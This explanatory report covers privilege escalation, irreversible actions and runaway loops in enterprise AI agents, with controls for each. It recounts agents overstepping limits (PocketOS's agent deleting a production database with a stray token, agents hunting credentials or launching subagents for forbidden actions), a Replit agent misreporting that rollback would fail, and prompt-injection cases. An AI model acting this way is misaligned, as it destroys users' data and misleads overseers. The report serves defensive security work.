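# Privilege escalation, irreversible actions and runaway loops in enterprise AI agents: how they happen and how to prevent them

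## How enterprise agents work and where their authority comes from

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process documents and manage servers. To do this work, an agent needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of identity. It also needs tools, which are the operations its builders let it request, such as a database query or a mail search. Credentials and tools together determine the agent's authority, meaning the set of actions it can carry out. Privilege escalation means gaining authority that nobody intended to grant. Even without a break-in, an agent can escalate its privileges, cause irreversible damage or repeat work until someone notices the cost.

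In a hypothetical company, a finance administrator builds an invoice assistant for 200 employees. The assistant can read mail, look up and edit supplier records, propose payments, and start other agents to share the work. The administrator can see 40,000 supplier records and approve payments, while a typical user can see 500 records and cannot approve payments.

### The loop

A language model on its own can only produce text. *How tool use works*, documentation from the AI company Anthropic for developers who build on its Claude models, says that "the model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions. Suppose an employee asks the invoice assistant whether the company has paid a printing firm's March invoice.

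1. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: standing instructions, the employee's question and a description of each tool.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, here a look-up of the printing firm's record.
3. The harness runs the look-up. It presents a credential to the supplier database, and the database returns the record.
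4. The harness adds the record to the context and sends everything back to the model, which either requests another tool or writes an answer.

The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* calls each round trip a turn and notes that a complex coding task can chain dozens of tool calls. GitHub's *agent loop* documentation describes the same cycle for its Copilot coding assistant.

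Authority enters at step 3. The model chooses an action, and the harness carries it out with a credential the model need not see, since the model receives only a tool's description and results, not its code. Whoever builds the harness decides whose credential it uses. If the invoice assistant uses the administrator's credential for every look-up, a user who can open 500 records directly can ask about all 40,000. This arrangement, in which an agent uses its builder's permissions for whoever runs it, is called creator authority.

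Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the model's choice at step *t* as

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

The model *f* samples the action *a*ₜ, given the user's prompt *p*, the trajectory *Tr* of all earlier actions and results, and the agent's stored memory *M*. The same request may therefore lead to different actions each time. The formula also has no separate input for commands, so an email from a stranger, which enters through the trajectory, can influence the next action just as the employee's prompt can.

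### What passes to a subagent

An agent starts a subagent with an ordinary tool call. In the kit described in Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the parent agent writes a task description and the harness starts a second loop with a fresh context. The subagent gets that description, its own standing instructions, the project's instruction file and a set of tool definitions. It does not get the parent's conversation or tool results, except in a special mode that copies the conversation. If the builder lists no tools for it, it gets every tool available to subagents. Only its final message goes back to the parent.

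Under these defaults, a subagent can have the tools to break a restriction it was never told about. Suppose an employee tells the invoice assistant to look into some overdue invoices "but don't change anything," and the assistant starts a subagent with the task "resolve the mismatch on invoice 4471." The subagent doesn't receive the conversation, so it won't see the ban on changes unless the parent repeats it. It can still edit supplier records unless the builder removed that tool. Rules set in the harness are more likely to carry over. Claude Code's built-in subagents inherit the parent's permission rules, according to Anthropic, and most of them run with a restricted set of tools.

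Credentials are harder to trace between agents. An O'Reilly article, whose author is developing a token protocol for this problem, argues that each handoff in a chain of agents either reuses the original token, which gives too much authority, or carries no token, which leaves no trace. These aren't quite the only options, since standards for exchanging one token for another already exist. But the invoice assistant could easily be reusing its original token. If its subagents make their edits through the same harness with the same credential, the supplier database cannot tell their edits from the parent's.

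The model also decides when to start subagents and how many. Subagents can start their own, and Anthropic warns that one prompt can grow into a tree of agents this way. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted Australian industry in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. They found that companies rarely connect agents to one another by design, whereas coding tools already start worker agents in parallel.

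### Why a valid login settles so little

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined two terms that still apply here. Authentication is verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation is granting that party access to certain information. In one of the paper's examples, an airline's reservation agent and boarding agent can both log in and make or cancel bookings, but only the boarding agent may print the passenger list. According to the paper, the biggest complication in a shared system is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user.

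With agents, an action can pass both checks and still be one that nobody wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, finds that none of the common credentials prevents this. A static API key works for anyone who holds it, so the receiving service cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. An OAuth token, the kind an app receives when a user clicks "Allow," is narrower, but a permission such as *email.send* doesn't specify the recipient or the task.

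The invoice assistant might change the printing firm's bank account number because an employee phoned the firm, confirmed the new number and asked for the change, or because the model misread an old letter. In both cases, the supplier database receives the same request with the same valid credential. Siu and colleagues treat security as a relation between an action and its context (who asked, and for what purpose), so inspecting the action alone cannot show whether it was legitimate.

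The classic way to limit the damage is least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. It reduces the blast radius, which is everything an agent could affect if it made a mistake or someone took it over. The rule is hard to follow with agents because their appeal is that nobody has to work out in advance which tools a task will need, which tempts builders to give them every available tool.

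*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical case. An organisation lets an update agent write anywhere in the file system so that it can install patches. An insider with no IT privileges asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both.

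Trimming the list of tools would not be enough for the invoice assistant. Surapani and colleagues extend least privilege to each call's arguments and the data it returns. The edit tool could accept a new phone number but refuse a new bank account. The look-up tool could return a payment date without the account number.

### The confused deputy and prompt injection

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating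 system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The part that wrote the output had been correct until Tymshare extended the compiler's permissions. The problem was "authority stemming from two sources." The compiler held both its user's authority and its own, and it had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant access to it. Users could then give the compiler only output files they could already write to.

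The compiler received its user's wishes through one known input, whereas an agent can pick up instructions from anything it reads. Prompt injection is text in that material that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a form of the confused deputy. In their example, which closely resembles the invoice assistant, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance subagent but leaves out the read-only limit. The subagent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment service makes the payment because it can check the caller's identity but not where the request originated.

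Filtering out anything that looks like an instruction is a poor fix, especially in finance, where an invoice is itself a request to pay someone. For this reason, Siu and colleagues object to definitions that count any instruction inside data as an attack. They say an indirect injection has occurred when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Their definition is better, but it is hard to apply while the agent is running, because someone must work out which piece of text led to which action.

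### Where the check belongs

Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to rank instructions by their source reduces how often the models propose unauthorised actions, but argue that neither training nor a prompt can be the final check. A model complies only with some probability, nobody can verify its behaviour against every possible input, and it leaves no record of a policy decision. The final check belongs at an enforcement point, which is code outside the model that allows or refuses each action before it takes effect. An earlier form of this idea is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of complete mediation, which requires a check of authority on every access to every object.

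The natural place for a check in the loop above is between steps 2 and 3, after the model's request and before the harness runs it. Anthropic lets builders attach code there that can change or block a call. A check in the harness can use information about the user, the task and the earlier steps, but it fails if someone later adds a tool that bypasses it. A check inside the supplier database is much harder to bypass, but it often has access to only a credential and a request. Surapani and colleagues recommend using both checks, which seems right for the invoice assistant because the harness can identify which of the 200 employees is asking, and the database can block a request even when the harness is wrong.

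Refusing a tool call does not end the run. The model receives the rejection as a tool result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Blocking one tool achieves little if another tool can access the same record.

### How permitted steps add up to harm

A single agent with valid credentials can cause irreversible damage. Suppose an employee asks the invoice assistant to tidy up duplicate suppliers, and it merges the records of firms that have similar names, overwriting their bank details. Its permissions cover every edit, and the database keeps no earlier versions. An action is irreversible if the company cannot undo its effects within an acceptable time and cost, so whether the merge is irreversible depends as much on the backups as on the agent. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to a news report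 of a smaller, everyday case, in which an assistant removed another customer from a gym's waiting list and could not reverse the change.

Authority can also grow through composition, where the output of one tool or agent feeds another. The invoice assistant is allowed to edit supplier records and to propose payments, which looks safe because a person approves the payments. Together, these permissions let it choose where the money goes, a power nobody granted it. It can change the printing firm's account number and then propose a payment to the firm, and the approver sees a familiar name and an expected amount. Nesting one agent inside another can have the same effect. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that lacks a permission, so it configures and launches a second agent to take the forbidden action.

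Repetition is harmful when there is no effective bound, meaning a limit that covers the whole repeated path and does not depend on the model deciding to stop. For example, an invoice and a purchase order might differ by two cents because of currency rounding. A subagent reports the mismatch, the assistant starts another subagent to resolve it, and that one reports the same mismatch. Each look-up is legitimate and uses few resources. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a larger scenario in which a small flaw leads agents to keep replanning and handing tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Anthropic's kit sets no default limit on turns or spending.

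In each of these cases, every step is permitted, but no one checks the overall effect. What to check and when to check it vary. A single deletion can cause an irreversible loss, so the check has to come before the call. In the payment fraud, no single call looks wrong, so catching it requires comparing calls across tools and agents. Runaway repetition is the easiest to detect because a well-placed counter is enough. Stopping the run usually stops the harm, though the company still has to pay the bill.

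These failures can start with a vague request or a rounding error, but an attacker can also trigger every one of them deliberately. The insider in the patching case got the firewall logs deleted by asking. Text hidden in an invoice can supply the new account number. In a sponge attack, someone sends inputs that make a system use up its computing power, memory or API calls. The audit log may not help much to distinguish malice from accident, because both appear as a trusted agent acting under its own valid identity.

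## Keep an agent with valid credentials from doing irreversible damage

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. The request carried a valid credential, and nobody had broken in. PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts, so we can trace the failure step by step and ask what would have stopped it.

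### How PocketOS lost its database

The fullest account is by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted the next day. The company was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane gives this sequence:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
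2. It set about fixing the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a key that lets software send Railway commands, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent a single *volumeDelete* request. Railway's API carried it out with no confirmation step, and the volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on. The deletion took nine seconds.
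5. The backups went too, because they were on the same volume. The newest one that PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest of the data.

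The customer recovered all its data, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on Railway's blog. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* attributes the same news to both companies. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, but its API destroyed them immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, extends the 48-hour delay (a "soft delete") to the API and cites this kind of incident as the reason.

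The two companies disagree about tokens and backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access, some limited to one workspace or project, and says PocketOS's token was the broadest kind, but also admits that Railway's set-up flow made that the easiest choice. Both could be right, because a project token, as Abdelwahab describes it, limits where a command can act but not which commands it allows, so Railway may never have offered a domains-only token.

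Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disaster recovery. Some copy clearly survived, but a backup that customers can neither see nor restore is not much help to them in an emergency.

Press accounts are less reliable. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says PocketOS gave the agent the API key and the agent misread an order to "clean up unused resources." Neither detail is in Crane's post. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, writes that PocketOS ran the agent against live infrastructure, but Crane says it was working in staging. Jacobs and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* both report a lasting loss of several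 months' data, which the recovery contradicts. Neither company's statement explains how a task in staging led the agent to a production volume.

### What the "confession" is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This answer is better treated as generated text than as an admission on the record, which is how Crane treats it. The model wrote a plausible answer from a context that already contained the rules and the deletion, and it could have written the same answer whatever had led to the deletion. A log would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation first, but there is no way to check whether it made the guess it described.

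An earlier case shows how misleading an agent's account of its own accident can be. In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a software-building platform, deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze. According to SFist (2025), it had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, and afterwards wrote that it had "panicked." It also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway, and Lemkin wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. After an accident, someone should try the restore procedure before asking the agent whether a restore is possible.

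Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Antipov (2026) reported in July, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a production database after mistaking it for a test database. That time the backups restored only part of the data.

### The agent or the infrastructure?

Crane blames Cursor and, more heavily, Railway. Abdelwahab puts more of the blame on the agent and the over-broad token. Both had interests to protect, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway sells hosting to people who build with agents.

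The agent can fairly be blamed for starting a repair that nobody had requested, looking for a credential outside its task, and sending a destructive command despite written rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a similar example, adapted from an internal incident log, of an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

If a more careful agent had stopped and asked, PocketOS would have kept its database that Friday, but the API would have stayed just as dangerous for the next script or tired engineer. Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer, antjanlaban, described in *Postgress volume lost* using the same API call to remove one of two conflicting volumes and picking the wrong one, which held production data. The post mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the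 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard.

If the agent had behaved the same way but the API had imposed its 48-hour delay, PocketOS would still have had an outage, but it could have undone the deletion itself.

The agent started the incident, but the infrastructure determined how much damage it did. The infrastructure deserves more attention from whoever approves such a system, because they can test whether an API deletes data immediately but can't guarantee that a model will never send a wrong request. PocketOS was also partly responsible, because it left a live token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup that it could restore without Railway's help.

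| Link in the chain | Control that would have broken it | Sign that the control is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A staging task turns into a deletion | A check outside the model that blocks deletions the user did not request | The only ban on deletion is a sentence in the prompt |
| The agent finds a stray token | Keeping tokens out of every file the agent can read | A search of those files turns up working tokens |
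| A token for domains can delete volumes | A token limited to one operation or, failing that, one environment | Nobody can say what each token permits |
| Work in staging reaches production | Separate accounts and credentials for each | The same token works in both |
| One call destroys the volume | Delayed deletion, or a second step that the agent cannot take | The API skips safeguards that the dashboard has |
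| The backups go too | Copies under credentials the agent cannot obtain | One login can delete both the data and the backup |
| Recovery takes more than a day | A rehearsed restore | Nobody knows when the last test restore succeeded |

Railway's changes address the immediate deletion and part of the backup problem, since Railway now delays the removal of backups too. They don't reduce the permissions of a stray, over-broad token.

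### Why the written rule did not stop it

The agent's instructions at PocketOS forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. But a rule in a prompt only makes a forbidden request less likely and cannot block it, and no code between Cursor and Railway's disks blocked this one.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 38 of those reports, the model ignored an instruction that was still in its context. In 28, the harness had dropped the instruction from the context while compressing a long session. Some reports involved both problems. Making models better at following instructions won't fix the second problem, because the model no longer receives the instruction. The reports are public complaints, so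 they are good evidence of how such failures happen but not of how often.

Moving the rule into code helps only if the code covers every route to the same effect. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports of a "shell loophole", in which the harness restricted its own file tools but the agent could still reach the same files by running arbitrary shell commands. Filters that search for dangerous commands do little better. If a filter bans *rm*, the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still delete them with *unlink*, *find -delete* or a line of Python. PocketOS's agent used *curl*, a common program for sending web requests, which many filters would allow. Railway's API was the one place that every such route had to go through, so it was the best place to enforce the rule.

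### Sort the actions before choosing controls

The first step is to list what the agent can do, starting from its credentials rather than its tools. An inventory of PocketOS's tools would have listed "shell" without showing what the agent could do with it. The list should include every operation the receiving system would accept for each credential the agent holds or could find. The next step is to sort those operations by what it would take to reverse them.

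*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible." Three groups are enough for most decisions, so the table counts "no effect" and "restorable" as undoable, and the two classes between "restorable" and "irreversible" as recoverable at a cost. The examples come from the invoice assistant.

| Group | What puts an action here | Example | Control |
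|---|---|---|---|
| Undoable | The company saved the earlier state, can restore it unaided, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change | Correcting a supplier's phone number when the database keeps earlier versions | Run it, log it and tell the user |
| Recoverable at a cost | A repair exists but takes money, effort or someone else's help | Merging supplier records when only last night's backup has the old ones | Delay it or hold it for a second step; allow small cases within a set budget |
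| Irreversible | No repair exists, or information has reached an outsider | Emailing one supplier's bank details to another | Remove the tool, or have a person approve each use |

An unclassified action should count as irreversible until someone classifies it. The classification should depend on the arguments as well as the tool, since the same email tool can be used to message a colleague or a stranger.

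Sorting tools by reversibility takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 real tools and put 115 of them, about 21%, in the irreversible class. When Sufi rechecked 148 of the ratings with an AI assistant, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the 73 that differed were more severe. Much of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it. A company will face the same questions and should write down its answers. Tool makers' labels don't settle them. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a maker mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but not as "recoverable at a cost."

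It is worth trying to move an action into a safer group before adding an approval step. For example, merging duplicate suppliers takes work to reverse if the only copy of the old records is in last night's backup, but a history table makes the merge easy to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that making an action easier to reverse once it has happened requires changing the tools, not the prompt, planner or model. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and a better model may take fewer wrong actions to begin with, but the argument seems right as advice on where to spend engineering time.

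### What each control costs and misses

A scoped token works only for named operations in named places. If the token could only have managed domains, the request to delete the volume would have failed. But someone has to create, renew and keep track of many small tokens, and work stops whenever a scope is too narrow. Scoping also doesn't prevent damage inside the scope, so an agent whose job includes deleting volumes can still delete the wrong one. Short-lived tokens help a little more, because a forgotten copy soon expires. It also helps to issue the token to the agent itself instead of borrowing one from whoever built it. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's agent connection, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent cannot go rogue through it. That may be true, but PocketOS's agent didn't need the connection because it had a shell and a stray token.

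Separating environments means that an agent's staging credentials don't work in production. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, chose this fix after the Lemkin deletion, and Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying it would prevent a repeat "categorically." That is true for agents that only need a test copy. A company that separates environments has to pay for a second set of systems and for keeping it realistic. The separation doesn't help with the invoice assistant, which has to edit live supplier records.

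Delayed deletion costs little and would have saved PocketOS most of its trouble. But it retains data that someone may be legally obliged to erase, and it can confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, Railway user meirelon saw a deleted volume still on the list, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could easily do the same. The length of the delay matters too. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen. Delaying deletion also doesn't protect against overwriting. If the invoice assistant saves a wrong account number over the correct one, the delay does not preserve the old number.

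Backups also protect against overwriting, provided the agent cannot access them. An operator can check this by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to delete one. Git, the version-control system most programmers use to undo changes, fails this test in its usual set-up because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete, as Zhong and colleagues point out. Separate backups need storage, take time to restore and don't include changes made since the last copy.

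Restoring a saved copy can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four variants they tried, the restore erased both changes. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved the second writer's work, but when both had changed the same line, a person had to decide what to do. A restore test on a system that nobody else is using will miss this problem.

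A dry run reports what a command would change without changing it. In PocketOS's case, it could have shown the volume's name and environment before the command ran. But somebody has to build the preview for each tool, the data may change between the preview and the real run, and a person or a program has to check the result. The agent can do some of this checking itself. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that lists the actual effects of each command and lets the agent reverse them. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the task.

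YoloFS caught those three with a two-step commit. Every change goes into a holding area, and only the user can apply it to the real files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without it (99%) and interrupted the user less. The agent must be unable to perform the second step, or that step is just another API call. This is why Crane demands a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message. Two-step commits make people wait for their changes, and they cannot contain effects that happen immediately, such as sending an email or revealing a password to the agent.

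### Human approval and its limits

The usual answer for whatever remains is to ask a person, but the approvals quickly add up. Suppose each of the invoice assistant's 200 users sets off five actions a day. Approving all 1,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take 8.3 hours, more than a full working day for one person. If the company asks only about the 2% that are irreversible, the 20 approvals take 10 minutes.

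The 2% is an assumption, and the number of approvals depends on it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify almost a million tool calls from the company's customers, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That rate would mean eight approvals a day. But nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and an agent that writes to suppliers all day will have a higher rate.

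Waghmare and Sufi got a much less encouraging result. They replayed 1,209 ordinary benchmark runs through a gate that required approval for irreversible actions and those recoverable at a cost. It would have interrupted 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or 22%, slightly more than a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes. At that rate, the invoice assistant would need 217 approvals a day, which would take 1.8 hours. Classifying actions therefore doesn't reduce the number of approvals by itself. The reduction comes from covering the actions recoverable at a cost with delays, holding areas and backups, so that nobody has to approve them.

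People also miss far more dangerous commands than the approval procedure assumes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test so far, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with its own automated reviewer, and the testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk. An engineer guarding a real database would probably do better, but nobody has measured how much better.

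Fatigue only partly explains why people approve actions they should refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or refuse each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. They allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, and 12 of the 34 approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet. Eighteen prompts is too few to cause much fatigue, so they may have approved these actions because they found them helpful. Another group could set standing rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that came up. Leaving the rules for irreversible actions to individual users therefore looks unwise.

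More prompts can even make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability after ℓ reviews is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches everything at first and only one dangerous action in five from the 65th review on. In the simulation, sending 64% of actions to this reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. Turan assumed the curve and did not fit it to real people, so the model cannot tell a company where its own limit lies. It does point to an attack, in which someone buries one harmful request under dozens of dull ones.

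With twenty approvals a day, the invoice assistant's reviewer would stay well below 50 prompts and have time to read each one properly, since three minutes apiece comes to an hour. The content of the prompt matters as much as the time. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the prompt displayed a command whose effects the user could not have worked out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, recommends making it clear whether an action is reversible. It also warns against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. *POLAR* (2026) goes further and works out the sequence of recovery steps, so that the reviewer can inspect it before agreeing. For the invoice assistant, a useful prompt would give the supplier's name, the old and new account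 numbers, and the time after which the bank can no longer recall a payment.

Software can do some of the reviewing. In the system described in *Magentic-UI* (2025), developers label each action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system always asks the user about "always" actions and never about "never" actions, and a second language model decides whether a "maybe" needs approval. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated a vague request, such as "clean up the PR," as permission. This is reasonable protection for actions whose damage a company can repair. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's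 actions beforehand.

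## Establish whose permissions an agent uses

Approval prompts and backups limit the damage from a bad action, but they don't check whether the person who asked for it had permission. The supplier database allows or refuses the action based on the credential it receives, so whoever approves the invoice assistant needs to know whose credential the assistant uses. It could belong to the agent's builder, its user, a shared service account (a login for software) or the agent itself.

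| Whose credential | What the database sees | What its log records | When it is the practical choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The creator's | The finance administrator, whoever asked | The administrator's name on every action | Rarely, though some scheduled agents had no other option |
| The current user's | The employee who asked | The employee's name, often with no sign of the agent | Each person should get only what they may see |
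| A shared service account | One software account | The same account for every user and agent | An old system offers a single login for all software |
| The agent's own | This particular agent | The agent's name, and the user's only if the harness sends it | Scheduled work that belongs to no single employee |

When an agent acts with the user's credentials, the database can apply the limits it already has for that user. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, such an action runs under the signed-in user's identity, and Microsoft notes that the agent cannot do anything the user's account doesn't allow. The drawback is that if text hidden in an invoice makes the agent change an account number, the database records that the user changed it.

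A shared service account keeps working when staff leave, but it needs enough permissions for every agent that uses it. If the invoice assistant shares an account with a payroll agent, the assistant's credential also gives it access to salaries, and nobody can tell from the log which agent read them.

Giving the agent its own identity makes the log clearer. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of this for Dataverse, its business database. Administrators create an identity for the agent, assign it security roles and follow its actions in the audit log. But a separate identity doesn't prevent escalation. If it can read all 40,000 supplier records and the agent answers anyone who asks, the agent's users can reach all of those records, just as they could with the administrator's credential.

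A scheduled agent runs without a user signing in, so if the assistant lists overdue invoices at six every Monday morning, someone has to give it a credential in advance. The best choice is an identity of its own that can read due dates and little else. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the Copilot Studio triggers that start an agent on a schedule or after an event could use only the credentials of the person who built it. Microsoft later announced triggers that run in the background with the end user's credentials. The preview date was 30 July 2026, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio. Triggers built on Power Automate, Microsoft's workflow tool, still work as before, so older scheduled agents probably still use their creators' credentials.

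The practitioner's guide *Secure Authentication for Autonomous Agents in Copilot Studio* (reshmee.netlify.app) recommends treating those credentials like a service account's and giving them minimal privileges. That is difficult with a real person's account, because the finance administrator needs the privileges for other work.

### Maker credentials in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio lets employees build agents with little or no code. Microsoft calls the person who builds an agent its maker, and its names for creator authority are "maker-provided credentials" and "author authentication." The invoice assistant could acquire the administrator's reach in four ordinary steps:

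1. The administrator adds a tool that connects to the supplier database, and signs in to set up the connection.
2. The tool has a setting called "Credentials to use," which offers end-user or maker-provided credentials. The administrator chooses maker-provided credentials, perhaps to save colleagues from signing in.
3. The administrator publishes the assistant and shares it with 200 employees.
4. An employee asks about a supplier. The assistant runs the look-up through the administrator's connection, and the database returns the record because the administrator may see it.

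The employee never learns the administrator's password and doesn't need to.

People can have sensible reasons for this choice. Duffy (2026) wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a system for handling service requests, by asking an agent. Duffy had read-only access and thought that was enough, so in January switched the tool to maker-provided credentials, which worked. Read-only access prevents accidental deletions, but the agent could still overshare, depending on what else Duffy's account can read and how freely the tool can search.

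In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten common misconfigurations its security researchers find in real agents. One is author authentication, which gives every user the maker's permissions. Makers often turn it on for convenience during testing and leave it on when they publish the agent. Other items on the list make this worse. Sharing the agent with the whole company gives every employee the maker's access, and turning off sign-in gives it to anyone with the link. A forgotten agent may also still have a working connection. Microsoft gives the example of a simple help desk agent that has more than half of the ten problems. A support worker connects it to an internal database and doesn't require users to sign in.

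Microsoft's account of the default is confusing. The same article describes maker credentials as the default for "certain tools" and end-user credentials as the default for tools in Copilot Studio. Microsoft's page on its automatic security scan also lists user authentication as the default for connectors and workflows. Most new tools probably start with end-user credentials, the safer setting, and a few don't. Whatever the default, makers can choose either setting unless an administrator changes this. The scan's warning about switching to maker credentials goes to the maker who has just chosen to switch. Microsoft admits that security teams rarely get a signal when someone creates an agent like the one on the help desk.

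### What administrators can block

An administrator can stop makers from providing the credentials their agents use. In the Power Platform admin center, where companies manage Copilot Studio, each environment (a separate workspace with its own agents and rules) has a setting called "Control maker credential options." Microsoft warns that turning off maker-provided credentials affects existing agents as well as new ones. Every tool in the environment, including workflows that agents call as tools, immediately switches to end-user credentials. Users then have to sign in to each connected service and can access only what their own accounts allow.

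Once the setting changes, scheduled and background agents that relied on the maker's credentials fail because nobody is there to sign in. An administrator should list these agents before changing the setting, and either give them another credential or move them to a separate environment with tighter sharing. If an environment belongs to a group, the group's setting applies and nobody can make an exception for that environment.

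Microsoft has repeatedly moved the general release of this control. Its first notice, which survives as handsontek's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication*, gave a date of 19 September 2025. Two later notices on itelio's site gave 30 October 2025 and 25 August 2026. The preview has been available since 3 September 2025, according to Microsoft's release plan. Microsoft's *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026), a roadmap entry from July, still listed the control as "in development." None of these documents confirms the general release, but Microsoft's instructions are written as if administrators can use the setting. Administrators can check most quickly by looking for it on the environment's Features page.

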